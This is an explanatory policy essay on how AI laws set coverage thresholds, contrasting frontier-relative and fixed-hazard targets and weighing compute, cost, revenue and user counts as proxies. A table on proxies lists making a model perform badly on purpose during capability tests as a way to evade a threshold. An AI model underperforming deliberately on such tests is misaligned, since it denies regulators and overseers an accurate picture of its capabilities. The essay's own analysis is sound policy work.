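# Frontier-relative and fixed-hazard thresholds in the regulation of AI developers

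## Two groups of models a law can aim at

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rarely apply to every company that builds it. A coverage threshold is the test that determines which models or developers are subject to such a law's duties, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or reporting serious accidents. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act each contain one. A legislature may want to cover the models at or near the best that exist at a given time, which is a frontier-relative target. Or it may want to cover every model above a set level of dangerous capability, however far behind the best that model is, which is a fixed-hazard target. While a dangerous capability is new, both targets cover roughly the same few companies. As the capability spreads, they cover different companies, and a threshold that suits one target no longer suits the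 other.

### What a coverage threshold does

A developer needs to know whether a law applies before it trains a model, because some duties begin with training. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 people from universities, think tanks and AI companies, lists this advance knowledge among the requirements for a legal definition. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so drafters use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the capability at issue. A developer's revenue can serve as one. Regulators in Washington and Brussels chose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one NVIDIA A100 chip, which performs about 1.9×10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, a training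 run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 53,000 of these chips running for a week.

Heim and Koessler treat a compute threshold as an initial filter. A developer whose model exceeds it has to notify a regulator, evaluate the model and assess its risks. They argue that evaluations are a better basis than a count of operations for deciding which safeguards the model then needs. EU platform law similarly requires an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess its systemic risks, whatever those turn out to be.

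AI companies have written safety frameworks, documents in which they commit themselves to certain precautions. A framework threshold is a capability level in such a document that triggers safeguards. For example, a company might promise to secure the parameters of any model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. A statute can require developers to write a framework and follow it, but a developer below the statute's coverage threshold doesn't need one. Its model can therefore reach the capability that worries the legislature without triggering any duty. A law full of references to biological weapons may still have a frontier-relative target, because the target depends on who must comply.

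Capabilities can spread through open-weight models and through distillation. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and modify. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it gains similar abilities at lower cost. In an early case, in March 2023, Stanford researchers tried to recreate ChatGPT by tuning Meta's language model LLaMa on sample answers from an OpenAI model. Anderljung and colleagues put the cost at less than $600, which excludes what Meta had spent on LLaMa.

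### The two groups, and three phases

Suppose that a single number c(m) measures how good a model m is at something dangerous, and let F(t) be the highest value that any model has reached by time t. Choose a margin d and a hazard level H, a stated degree of dangerous capability. Then at time t:

- the frontier group is every model with c(m) ≥ F(t) − d;
- the hazard group is every model with c(m) ≥ H.

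F(t) − d moves up whenever somebody trains a better model. H stays where it is.

A single number is a simplification. A model may be strong at breaking into computers and weak at biology, so strictly, each hazard has its own c, F and H. The margin d is also a choice, and researchers have mostly defined it in terms of compute because they can count compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, look at models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. They call a compute threshold that moves with the largest run a frontier-connected threshold.

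How the groups relate depends on where F(t) stands.

1. F(t) is below H. The hazard group is empty. A frontier group exists, as it always does, but none of its members has the dangerous capability.
2. F(t) has reached H, and F(t) − d has not yet passed it. Any model at or above H is now within d of the best one, so the whole hazard group lies inside the frontier group. The frontier group may also hold models that are near the top and still short of H.
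3. F(t) − d has passed H. The nesting turns inside out. Every frontier model is above H, while the hazard group also takes in former leaders and any follower that has climbed past H.

When F(t) − d equals H, the two groups are identical. Before then, a frontier-relative law covers every hazardous model and possibly some harmless ones; afterwards, it covers only the most capable hazardous models. If the frontier advances steadily by g a year, the middle phase, when F(t) is between H and H + d, lasts d/g years, so a margin equal to eighteen months of progress makes that phase last eighteen months. But progress may not be steady. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish performance, a direct technical score such as a model's error on test data, from capability, the problems a model can solve in the world. On their account,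 performance improves smoothly, but a capability may appear abruptly. A single release could then move F(t) from below H to more than d above it, skipping the middle phase.

Which groups a follower falls into depends on its lag, the time between the first model reaching a capability level and the follower reaching it. If the frontier has advanced by less than d in that time, the follower is in both groups. If it has advanced by more, the follower is only in the hazard group, and even a perfectly executed frontier-relative law does not cover it.

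### Why one group can stay small while the other grows

Pilz and colleagues offer a simple model of both movements. In it, a developer gets performance p = f(i), where i is its spending on training compute. Chips get cheaper and training methods get better, so the same spending buys more each year, and f at time t+1 lies above f at time t for every i. The spending needed to reach a given level of performance therefore falls, and more developers can afford it. This is the access effect, and it can be large. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is the rise in performance at a fixed level of spending, and it benefits every developer, including the richest. So the leaders move further past H in the same years that others reach it. Pilz and colleagues add that the largest spenders have historically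 raised their budgets faster than the rest, which widens the gap further.

A model drops out of the frontier group when enough better models appear, even if its own capabilities stay the same. To stay in the group, a developer has to keep training better models at roughly the leaders' pace, and the number of firms able to pay for that may not rise much. A model that has reached H stays in the hazard group because it does not lose the capability when a better model appears. A model may also enter the hazard group after its main training run, since techniques applied later can add a good deal of capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements are worth as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute. A developer can in principle shut a model down, but not if its weights are open. The chairs of a 2023 summit roundtable said in a UK government summary that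 it is impossible to withdraw an open access model that has dangerous capabilities.

Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run, with little change from 2025 to 2028. Above a fixed line of 10²⁵ FLOP, they forecast a median of 165 models by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before. These counts are based on compute rather than capability, and a fixed compute line only roughly approximates a fixed hazard level. If anything, it understates the spread of models at that level, because better methods let developers reach it with less compute, and the count leaves out models below the line.

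The frontier group can stay small, but it won't necessarily. Pilz and colleagues point out that many applications have a performance ceiling, and that followers catch up when the leaders get near it. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been above 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s. In the terms used here, F(t) flattens and more and more models come within d of it. The hazard group only grows as long as H stays the same, but the harm done by a fixed level of capability can change. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, note that a once risky model may stop being risky as society builds defences, some of them with the help of other AI models. A legislature could then reasonably raise H, which would shrink the group.

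### Where the two ideas come from

Both targets date from 2023, when policy writers adopted the phrase "frontier AI" without agreeing on its meaning. In July of that year, Anderljung and colleagues used it for highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks) that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Their examples include letting a non-expert design and synthesise new biological or chemical weapons. This definition is based on hazard, so it includes a dangerous model even if it is three years behind the leader, and excludes the leading model if it is harmless.

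The white paper also records a disagreement among its authors. Some of them preferred to define frontier AI development as work that pushes the limits of what AI can do, because under the hazard definition somebody must judge how likely a model is to be dangerous before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it. A footnote quotes a similar, earlier definition from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, which covers models "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models" that also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities.

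The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), published in October to introduce the international meeting at Bletchley Park, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This definition does not mention danger, but the paper bases the summit's scope on the most dangerous capabilities, which it places at the frontier and in some narrow, specialised systems. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the same meeting that did not represent official policy, repeats the definition and says the term then mainly referred to the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The EU AI Act uses a phrase similar to "match or exceed".

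"Today's" is ambiguous. If it means October 2023, the definition sets a fixed capability level, roughly that of the chatbots just named, and more models exceed it every year. If it means the day someone applies the definition, the level rises as the leading models improve. The second reading seems to be the intended one, since the introduction also includes a commitment to establish where the frontier currently is "and where it may advance to in the future". But the wording alone doesn't settle the question, and a drafter who borrows it can remove the ambiguity by adding a date or stating that no fixed date applies.

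Few people felt the need to choose between a hazard target and a frontier target because both led to the same provisional rule. In the white paper's assessment, F(t) was still below H, since the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities as dangerous as its definition required. The best guess about which models would first have them was the next generation of leading models. The white paper therefore suggested that regulators start with models that advance the state of the art, identified by some very large amount of compute such as 10²⁶ FLOP. It also foresaw that the two targets would eventually diverge, because once somebody had identified models with dangerous capabilities, it would become possible to pick out training runs likely to produce the same capabilities without reaching the state of the art.

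By 2025, Erben and colleagues had explicitly asked whether the main goal of the EU's compute threshold was to learn what is coming by identifying the first models to cross it, or to capture every model at a particular capability level. The second goal would mean lowering the threshold as methods improve.

### Five invented developers

The table shows five fictitious developers a little over a year after the first model reached H. The frontier has since gained more than d, so F(t) − d is now above H.

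| Invented developer | Training compute | Annual revenue | Capability | In the frontier group | In the hazard group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the leader | 5×10²⁶ FLOP | $60 billion | above H | yes | yes |
| B, a new laboratory at the frontier | 3×10²⁶ FLOP | $50 million | above H | yes | yes |
| C, a rich follower | 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP | $20 billion | below H | no | no |
| D, an efficient open-weight developer | 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP | $300 million | reached H about a year after the first model | no | yes |
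| E, a small firm that distils | 5×10²⁴ FLOP | $10 million | reached H by distillation | no | yes |

C used more than twelve times as much compute as D but has the weaker model. This can happen because, as Pilz and colleagues observe, training at this scale is a hard engineering problem and access to compute does not guarantee a powerful result. C is below H, and H is now below F(t) − d, so C belongs to neither group. A frontier-connected threshold at one tenth of the largest run would still cover C, because a tenth of A's compute is 5×10²⁵ FLOP and C used three times that. Ranking the five by revenue gives another order again, with C second and B, a true frontier laboratory, fourth.

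D reached H with about a fortieth of A's compute, and E with about a hundredth. Everyone who downloads D's parameters also has a model above H. Running a trained model costs far less than creating one, so there may be many such people, and a threshold for developers does not cover those who only run the model.

In the month when A's model became the first to cross H, the hazard group consisted of A alone. If C was then within d of A, it counted as a frontier developer with no hazardous model. A law that covered exactly the frontier group would have included every developer with a hazardous model. About a year later the same law, unchanged and correctly enforced, covers only two of the four developers above H.

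## Deciding which group the law should reach

A drafter has to decide which group the law should reach before setting a threshold. Erben and colleagues thought science alone could not settle whether the EU's compute threshold should track the frontier, to show what is coming, or cover every model at a given capability level, because the answer depends on what the law is for. They still recommended tracking the frontier. Some of their reasons apply to any law, while others apply only to a law that relies on compute or that comes with the EU's other powers.

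### Ten to twenty models

They advised using a compute threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and not lowering it as a given level of capability took less compute to reach. For the EU, this meant raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, because they thought the lower one covered models of an earlier generation that probably posed no systemic risk.

A regulator that ties its compute threshold to a fixed capability level has to know how much less compute that level requires each year. Measuring this on the largest models takes experiments that Erben and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive, and improvements in efficiency tend to arrive suddenly. Lowering the threshold also brings in old models that used the same amount of compute with poorer methods and never had the capability, so the law would need a further condition, such as a cut-off date, to exclude them.

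The other objections to a low threshold are mostly about staff. Each assessment requires experts, and a low threshold would make the number of assessments unpredictable. The study projected how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at three dates up to August 2026, and across those dates its confidence intervals ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. No regulator can plan its hiring around a range that wide. A low threshold would also burden smaller developers and research institutions.

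The advice does not carry over to every law. The EU AI Act lets the Commission classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, and Erben and colleagues rely on this power to cover dangerous small models. A law without such a power would miss them. The measurement argument is also specific to compute, which is a good measure for identifying leaders but a poor one for tracking a fixed capability. A legislature concerned with the fixed capability could equally conclude that it needs a different measure.

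The advice also defines the frontier by a count, whereas the margin d defines it by distance from the best model. If thirty models are close together at the top, a margin includes all thirty, while a count of twenty leaves out ten that differ little from those it includes. Twenty models may also belong to only five or six companies.

### The case for starting at the frontier

New capabilities, including dangerous ones, usually appear first in the largest models. Pilz and colleagues cite GPT-4, the first training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, which showed previously unknown abilities in coding and mathematical reasoning. Heim and Koessler consider models beyond the current frontier the most important to cover, because their dangerous capabilities may be unprecedented and hard to predict. In mid-2024 that meant training runs of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Covering models a hundred times smaller would have given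 a wide margin of safety, but it would also have burdened companies whose models might turn out to be harmless.

The pattern has exceptions. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, ties it to the present structure of the industry and claims only that general-purpose frontier systems will often be first. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 took in the same year. Pilz and colleagues think that similar tools could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the frontier as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best, and concedes that specialised systems with dangerous abilities fall outside this definition. It suggests adding separate thresholds for particular risks, so that a system meeting any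 one of them would be covered.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article in the AI news outlet Transformer, described how a frontier rule could work. The regulator sets the threshold a little above the best existing models. Developers test every model that crosses it for specific dangers, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon. If they find none, the regulator raises the threshold and waits for the next generation. Only a handful of companies have to comply, and nobody runs thousands of tests on models that are very unlikely to be dangerous.

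This works until a test finds a danger. The regulator must then either raise the threshold again, and stop covering models at the level where it just found the danger, or hold it fixed, so that it no longer follows the frontier. Transformer explicitly left this question open, but in biology it may already need an answer. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) cites the safety documentation for Deep Research, in which OpenAI described its models as on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. She considered this forecast clear enough to justify starting to prepare defences.

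A frontier-relative threshold also limits the rule to developers that can afford to comply. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that small startups that cannot manage even a basic audit might give up on launching products. Compute is a fair guide to a developer's means, but only if the threshold rises over time. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10²⁵ FLOP at about $7 million and say that the price of computation falls by a factor of roughly 1.35 a year. At that rate, the cost would fall to about $1.6 million in five years, which many startups could afford. Concern about compliance costs therefore supports a threshold that rises with the frontier, but it supports a fixed threshold less each year.

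### The case for a fixed level

Toner distinguishes frontier targets from what she calls fixed-capability targets, and she puts help with biological weapons or with hacking critical infrastructure in the second group. A novice who wants to engineer smallpox in a garage needs a model with c(m) ≥ H, whatever the value of F(t). If several models qualify, the novice has reason to pick the one with the weakest safeguards, which may not be the most capable. A law that tightens safeguards only at the leading companies may therefore shift misuse to trailing companies' models without reducing it much.

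Followers may well have weaker safeguards. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expect developers' choices to vary more as the number of developers grows, with some omitting safeguards because they can affect product quality. They mention the French company Mistral, which released the weights of some models without safeguards so that users could test and refine their own moderation. Even when a developer installs safeguards, a small team with access to the weights can often remove them cheaply.

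A frontier-relative law can eventually allow a developer to publish the weights of a hazardous model, and nobody can recall weights once they are published. Suppose the law makes the developer protect the weights for as long as the model is within d of the best. If better models push it out of the frontier group two years later, the developer may then publish them.

A developer keeps control over a model that people can reach only through its servers. Once people run their own copies, the developer cannot watch for misuse or repair a safeguard, so any duty to test or restrain a downloadable model has to apply before release. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* treats detecting misuse as hopeless now that high-performing models can run on local hardware. That is right about downloaded copies but too sweeping for models that stay on the developer's servers.

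### What adaptation does to the hazard level

The case for a fixed level assumes that the level stays dangerous, but adaptation may make it less so. Bernardi and colleagues describe five steps from an AI system to its damage: development of a capability, diffusion, harmful use, initial harm and wider impact. Duties on developers act on the first two. Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" for measures that act on the later steps while the capability and its spread stay the same. For example, a criminal might use a model to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving up secrets. The company can limit the damage by making staff contact details harder to find, training people to recognise such emails and putting misleading documents on its servers, so that stolen files are worth less.

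H then rises as society builds defences, and whether a frontier-relative law misses anything becomes a question of timing. Let T be the time needed to build adequate defences against a capability. Let L be the lag of the first widely available model at H, and let w be the warning that defenders get before any model reaches H. If they start work when the warning comes, they finish in time if

T ≤ w + L.

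With T at four years, L at one year and w at six months, the capability is widely available for two and a half years before the defences are ready. During that time, the models people misuse may be ones that a frontier-relative law no longer covers or never covered.

Toner calls the window on the right-hand side an adaptation buffer, and she would extend it from both ends. Better forecasts lengthen w. Some leading companies already run trials that can improve forecasts by measuring how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. L gets longer when companies keep their newest models private and open equivalents appear only months or years later. Both w and L depend largely on what the leading developers do, so the adaptation argument supports requiring them to test their models and share the results.

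T differs a good deal between hazards. On hacking, Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) points to automated tools that have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match. These tools were free to anyone, and they became central to defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites in the early days of the internet, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

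Biological defences are slower to build because many are physical. Toner's examples include stockpiles of protective equipment, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Having the best model may not help much here either. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein-prediction model could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one.

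Governments have been slow to act on known dangers. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after they understood its effects. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience to controls on AI companies, but they explain that the United States has neglected it because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while the executive can act alone to restrict a company. They also believe that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. If so, controls on access gain very little time, but the defences are also unlikely to be ready.

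Toner accepts that the buffer may sometimes be too short. She also excludes the loss of human control over AI systems from her argument, because societies have no experience adapting to machines more capable than people. Pilz and colleagues add that if leading developers recognise a model as uncontrollable and hold it back, cheaper training will eventually let somebody else build one like it. A frontier-relative law could give early warning of that danger without providing lasting protection.

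A legislature with a fixed-hazard target should therefore review H separately for each hazard and raise it when defences against that hazard exist. Until then, a follower above H remains dangerous, however far ahead the leaders are.

### When many developers are above the level

Even if H stays where it is, duties on developers may stop working. Bernardi and colleagues warn that measures aimed at an absolute level of capability would affect more and more small actors, perhaps eventually individual citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable. Measures aimed at relative capability may remain feasible for longer. Toner imagines a nuclear weapon that needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

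A frontier-relative law can also end up covering many developers, if enough of them catch up to the frontier. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which this happens even without a performance ceiling, because each further increase in compute improves performance less. Regulators would then need either far more monitoring capacity or a new target.

The number of developers matters more for some duties than for others. Toner, like Kapoor and Narayanan, argues mainly against attempts to keep dangerous models out of people's hands indefinitely, and a single developer can defeat such an attempt. Suppose that ten developers are above H and a law stops nine of them from publishing weights. If the tenth works in a country with permissive rules and publishes, anyone can download a hazardous model, and the law has only delayed access. A duty to report incidents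 remains useful when one developer escapes it, because reports from nine developers give a regulator most of the information that reports from ten would give. Kapoor and Narayanan count transparency and auditing among the measures that both sides of their debate support.

Delay can still be useful, and Toner favours limited efforts to postpone a capability's wide availability because defenders can use the time. A restriction on publishing weights may be justified on this ground until an open-weight model reaches H. After that, the same restriction burdens the remaining developers as much as before but protects almost nobody from that capability. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments would respond by widening the controls, first requiring licences for open-weight models and then approval of each new release. Drafters can guard against this by stating in the law when the restriction ends.

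### Matching duties to targets

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the designer's task as determining which entities must comply with which obligations. Nothing in that description requires a single threshold for every obligation. Heim and Koessler would attach stricter duties to higher and more exclusive thresholds, and would let a crude proxy such as compute trigger mainly the less costly ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) is firmer, and rules out compute as the test of whether a risky activity may go ahead. On the arguments so far, the usual duties divide roughly like this:

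| Duty | Target it suits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of large planned training runs and of new capabilities | frontier-relative | Shows where new dangers may arise and gives defenders time |
| Open-ended testing for unknown dangers | frontier-relative | Expensive, and most likely to find something new in the most capable models |
| Testing for a known danger | fixed-hazard | A follower's model can do the same harm as a leader's |
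| Securing weights | fixed-hazard, until an open-weight model has the same capability | Before then, a thief gains something that nobody can download |
| Incident reports | fixed-hazard | Accidents and misuse happen wherever people use a dangerous model |

A leading developer's testers have to look for abilities that nobody has seen, while a follower's testers can check for one that others have already described. That check should cost less, especially if researchers build shared tests for it, as Pilz and colleagues urge. It is still too expensive to require of everyone. According to Transformer, compulsory evaluation of every new model would put many startups out of business. A fixed-hazard law therefore needs a filter that exempts models clearly below its threshold. It also has to allow for mistakes near the threshold because, as Heim and Koessler point out, testers find it hard to prove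 that a model lacks a capability.

A duty to secure a model's weights may come too late if it depends on capability, because governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it, and by then somebody may have stolen it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives this as a reason for using compute. A compute threshold can trigger the duty, and Heim and Koessler would then let a company relax its security if it shows that the model is below the capability level of concern. But for a developer that intends to publish its weights, a duty to secure them amounts to a ban on publication, which makes it the heaviest duty in the table for that developer. A legislature should want a finding that the model has actually reached H before making the ban permanent.

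Incident reports are cheaper, but a developer can report only what it knows. Bernardi and colleagues observe that AI's part in a harm is often indirect and hard to trace. A company that runs its model on its own servers can at least search its records. D, the invented open-weight developer, doesn't have these records because other people run its model. If a law covers D, the regulator can get test results before release, but it will have to learn about most accidents from victims or businesses that build products on D's model.

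## Choosing what to measure

Once a legislature has decided what a duty should target, it needs a quantity that developers can report and regulators can check. Heim and Koessler argue that a first filter should rely on something people can measure easily and early in a model's life. Compute and money meet that condition, but they are only loosely related to danger. The tests most closely related to danger require a finished model and a lot of expert time.

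| Proxy | Target it follows | Available before training? | Can outsiders check it? | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The frontier, if regulators keep raising the threshold; a fixed number soon follows neither | Yes, as an estimate | Roughly, from chip counts and cloud records | Leave runs or contributing models out of the count |
| Training cost | As for compute, with a different drift | Yes, as a budget | Poorly, because nobody has settled which costs count | Move salaries and experiments to another budget |
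| Company revenue | Neither | Yes | Yes, from audited accounts | Train the model in a separate company |
| General benchmarks | Either, depending on the reference model, though a hazard only loosely | No | Yes, with access to the model | Make the model do badly on purpose |
| Direct tests of dangerous capability | A fixed hazard level | No | Yes, with access and specialists | Make the model do badly, or test it half-heartedly |

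### Counting operations

Erben and colleagues describe two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach, which is usually 20 to 60 percent for language models. The other starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters in use at each step, and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct it. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, while a more detailed calculation gives 4.06×10²⁵.

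The two methods agree less well with each other, differing by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 models. A developer with estimates of 8×10²⁵ and 1.1×10²⁶ FLOP could claim to be on either side of a 10²⁶ threshold, so drafters have to specify which estimate counts. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and use their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which here is about 9.4×10²⁵ FLOP.

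Developers can make either estimate in advance. Erben and colleagues think developers typically know whether a run will exceed a threshold one to three weeks before the main training begins. Outsiders can roughly check the figure. Cloud companies keep usage records for billing, and a model that performs unusually well for its declared compute gives a regulator reason to ask questions. A developer could still split its run among several cloud companies or fail to report it.

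In Heim and Koessler's provisional ranking of metrics, compute does better than capability tests on ease of measurement, resistance to gaming and outside verification, but worse on correlation with risk. They consider compute hard to game because a developer that trains with less of it will generally get a weaker model. This argument is convincing for a frontier-relative target, since a company trying to build the best model would risk falling behind if it used less compute. It is less convincing for a fixed-hazard target, because a follower needs only enough compute to reach H, and that amount falls over time. Heim and Koessler regard this fall as gradual technical progress rather than circumvention, but either way the law fails to cover a hazardous model.

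The result also depends on which compute is counted. Erben and colleagues would include all computation that directly changes the final model's parameters, along with any that produces training material specific to that model. They would leave out compute spent on producing data that other developers could reuse, or on training the teacher model in distillation. E, the invented firm that distils, could therefore report 5×10²⁴ FLOP even if its teacher model took a hundred times as much. If a developer merges several trained models by combining their parameters, Erben and colleagues would count any shared starting model once and add the compute unique to each. But if existing models serve as the starting point for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts at a time, they would count only the largest. They concede that this might let someone hide compute by adding many slightly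 smaller models, although they had seen no evidence of it.

### How a fixed number drifts

How long a compute threshold stays useful depends on how fast the largest training runs grow and how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls.

The growth rate is fairly well established. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and Heim and Koessler report growth of about fourfold a year since 2010. If the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year, they will be ten times larger than a threshold set at the size of today's largest run after log 10 / log 4.5 ≈ 1.5 years. The time is 1.7 years with fourfold growth and 1.4 years with fivefold growth, so uncertainty about the past rate matters little. A slowdown in spending would matter more, since it would keep a fixed threshold near the frontier for longer.

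The rate at which efficiency improves is much harder to estimate. Erben and colleagues believed in 2025 that training compute was growing faster than algorithmic efficiency, but called the measurement uncertainty high. They also listed efficiency growing faster than compute among the developments that could make a compute threshold ineffective. It therefore makes sense to try one efficiency rate below 4.5 and one above it.

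Suppose the first model to reach H took 2×10²⁶ FLOP to train, in the largest training run at the time. If efficiency improves by a factor of e each year, the compute needed to reach H after t years is 2×10²⁶ / eᵗ. If e is 3, a developer can reach H with less than 10²⁶ FLOP after about 8 months and with less than 10²⁵ after about 33 months. If e is 6, the compute needed falls below those levels after about 5 and 20 months.

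| Years since the first model at H | Largest run | One tenth of the largest run | Compute needed for H, e = 3 | Compute needed for H, e = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2×10²⁶ | 2×10²⁵ | 2×10²⁶ | 2×10²⁶ |
| 1 | 9×10²⁶ | 9×10²⁵ | 6.7×10²⁵ | 3.3×10²⁵ |
| 2 | 4.1×10²⁷ | 4.1×10²⁶ | 2.2×10²⁵ | 5.6×10²⁴ |
| 3 | 1.8×10²⁸ | 1.8×10²⁷ | 7.4×10²⁴ | 9.3×10²³ |

A frontier-relative threshold set at one tenth of the largest training run has to rise by a factor of 4.5 a year, and a threshold that follows H has to fall by a factor of three or six a year. Even at a factor of three, the ratio between the two thresholds changes by a factor of 13.5 each year, and they cross after about 11 months.

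A threshold fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP starts at half the size of the largest run. Three years later, it is about 180 times smaller than the largest run, which is too low to single out frontier models because it also covers models far behind them. It is also too high to catch every developer that reaches H, because even at the slower rate, it has been possible to reach H with less than 10²⁶ FLOP for more than two years.

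These dates assume the best methods available at the time. A follower that doesn't know those methods will need more compute or time, while one that distils another model or starts from open weights may get there sooner. Efficiency also improves at different rates for different abilities. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 45 to 68 percent with about 2 percent more compute. Reaching 80 percent on the same test had earlier taken models of around 34 billion parameters. Small models still seem less flexible across subjects than larger ones, so an efficiency rate measured on mathematics could be quite wrong for biology.

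Regulators could adjust the compute count for better methods by using effective compute, which is the amount of compute a model would have needed to perform as well if methods had not improved since a reference date. If methods become three times as efficient each year (e = 3), a run of 10²⁵ FLOP two years after that date would count as 9×10²⁵. A fixed threshold in these units would stay at roughly the same capability. But calculating effective compute requires choosing a measure of performance and waiting until the model exists. Heim and Koessler think companies can use it internally, where they have the necessary data, but advise regulators against it for now.

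### Money and users

A threshold in dollars drifts differently because a fixed budget buys more compute each year, by a factor of about 1.35 at the rate Erben and colleagues use. If the compute used in the largest runs keeps growing 4.5 times a year, a fixed cost threshold takes about 1.9 years to fall a factor of ten behind, compared with 1.5 years for a fixed compute threshold. But a cost threshold stops matching a given hazard level sooner. With e at 3, the cost of reaching H falls by a factor of about four a year and is down to a twentieth after 26 months, while the compute required takes 33 months to fall that far. Cost is also harder to measure. Erben and colleagues note that it is unclear whether to include researchers' pay and the cost of experiments, and they see little advantage over counting operations.

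Revenue has even less to do with the model. A new laboratory can train a frontier model before it has many customers, and a large company can earn billions from other products. Of the five invented developers, a threshold of $100 million in revenue would cover A, C and D, even though C's model is neither at the frontier nor above H. It would miss E, as well as B, whose model is at the frontier and above H.

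Revenue has practical advantages. A company knows last year's figure before it starts training, auditors can confirm it, and a revenue threshold exempts firms that could not afford to comply. Drafters can count the revenue of affiliates so that a large company cannot avoid the threshold by training its models in a small subsidiary. Revenue is therefore suitable for limiting a law's burden, but the law needs another measure to identify the dangerous or leading models.

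In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) favour thresholds based on the number of users over those based on compute. Their paper for the think tank CERRE, which had support or input from Amazon and Microsoft among others, argues that compute thresholds direct everyone's effort towards the threshold itself and away from the properties of the model. They say the number of users works for any technology, is harder to game, and reflects how many people a faulty model could affect.

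That is a good argument about accidents. Heim and Koessler likewise rate user numbers as closely related to some risks but only weakly related to others, such as the theft and misuse of a model before release. A novice who uses a model to build a weapon counts as only one user. D cannot count its users, because people download its model and run it themselves, and E's model can be above H with hardly any users. User numbers therefore track a third target, the models that many people rely on, whether or not those models are at the frontier or above H.

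### What the count misses

The link between compute and capability is strongest for pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict the next token. Post-training then adapts the model, for instance to follow instructions. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. Post-training usually added only about 1 percent more, and scaling laws, the measured relationships between compute and performance, described only pre-training.

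Reinforcement learning has weakened that advice. In this kind of post-training, the model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Erben and colleagues cite R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose post-training took roughly 20 percent of its compute but improved its reasoning disproportionately compared with the gains from the other 80 percent. They caution that this is a single example, but they include post-training in their count.

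A model in reinforcement learning often generates its own training material, which raises the question of whether to count the compute used to generate it. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4×10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and about 10¹¹ FLOP to learn from it. A developer that reported only the learning step would leave out more than 99 percent of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the games were tailored to that program.

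Other methods use too little compute to count under any rule. The research institute AllenAI adapted its open model Tülu 405B from a model trained with about 4×10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues estimate that one phase of this work, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, took about 5×10²⁰ FLOP, roughly an 80,000th of the original training compute. That phase raised the model's average score only from 58.2 to 61.2, but such methods can improve particular abilities much more. Compute thresholds would stop working if developers came to rely mainly on improvements to existing models that use little compute, though Erben and colleagues saw no sign of such a shift in 2025.

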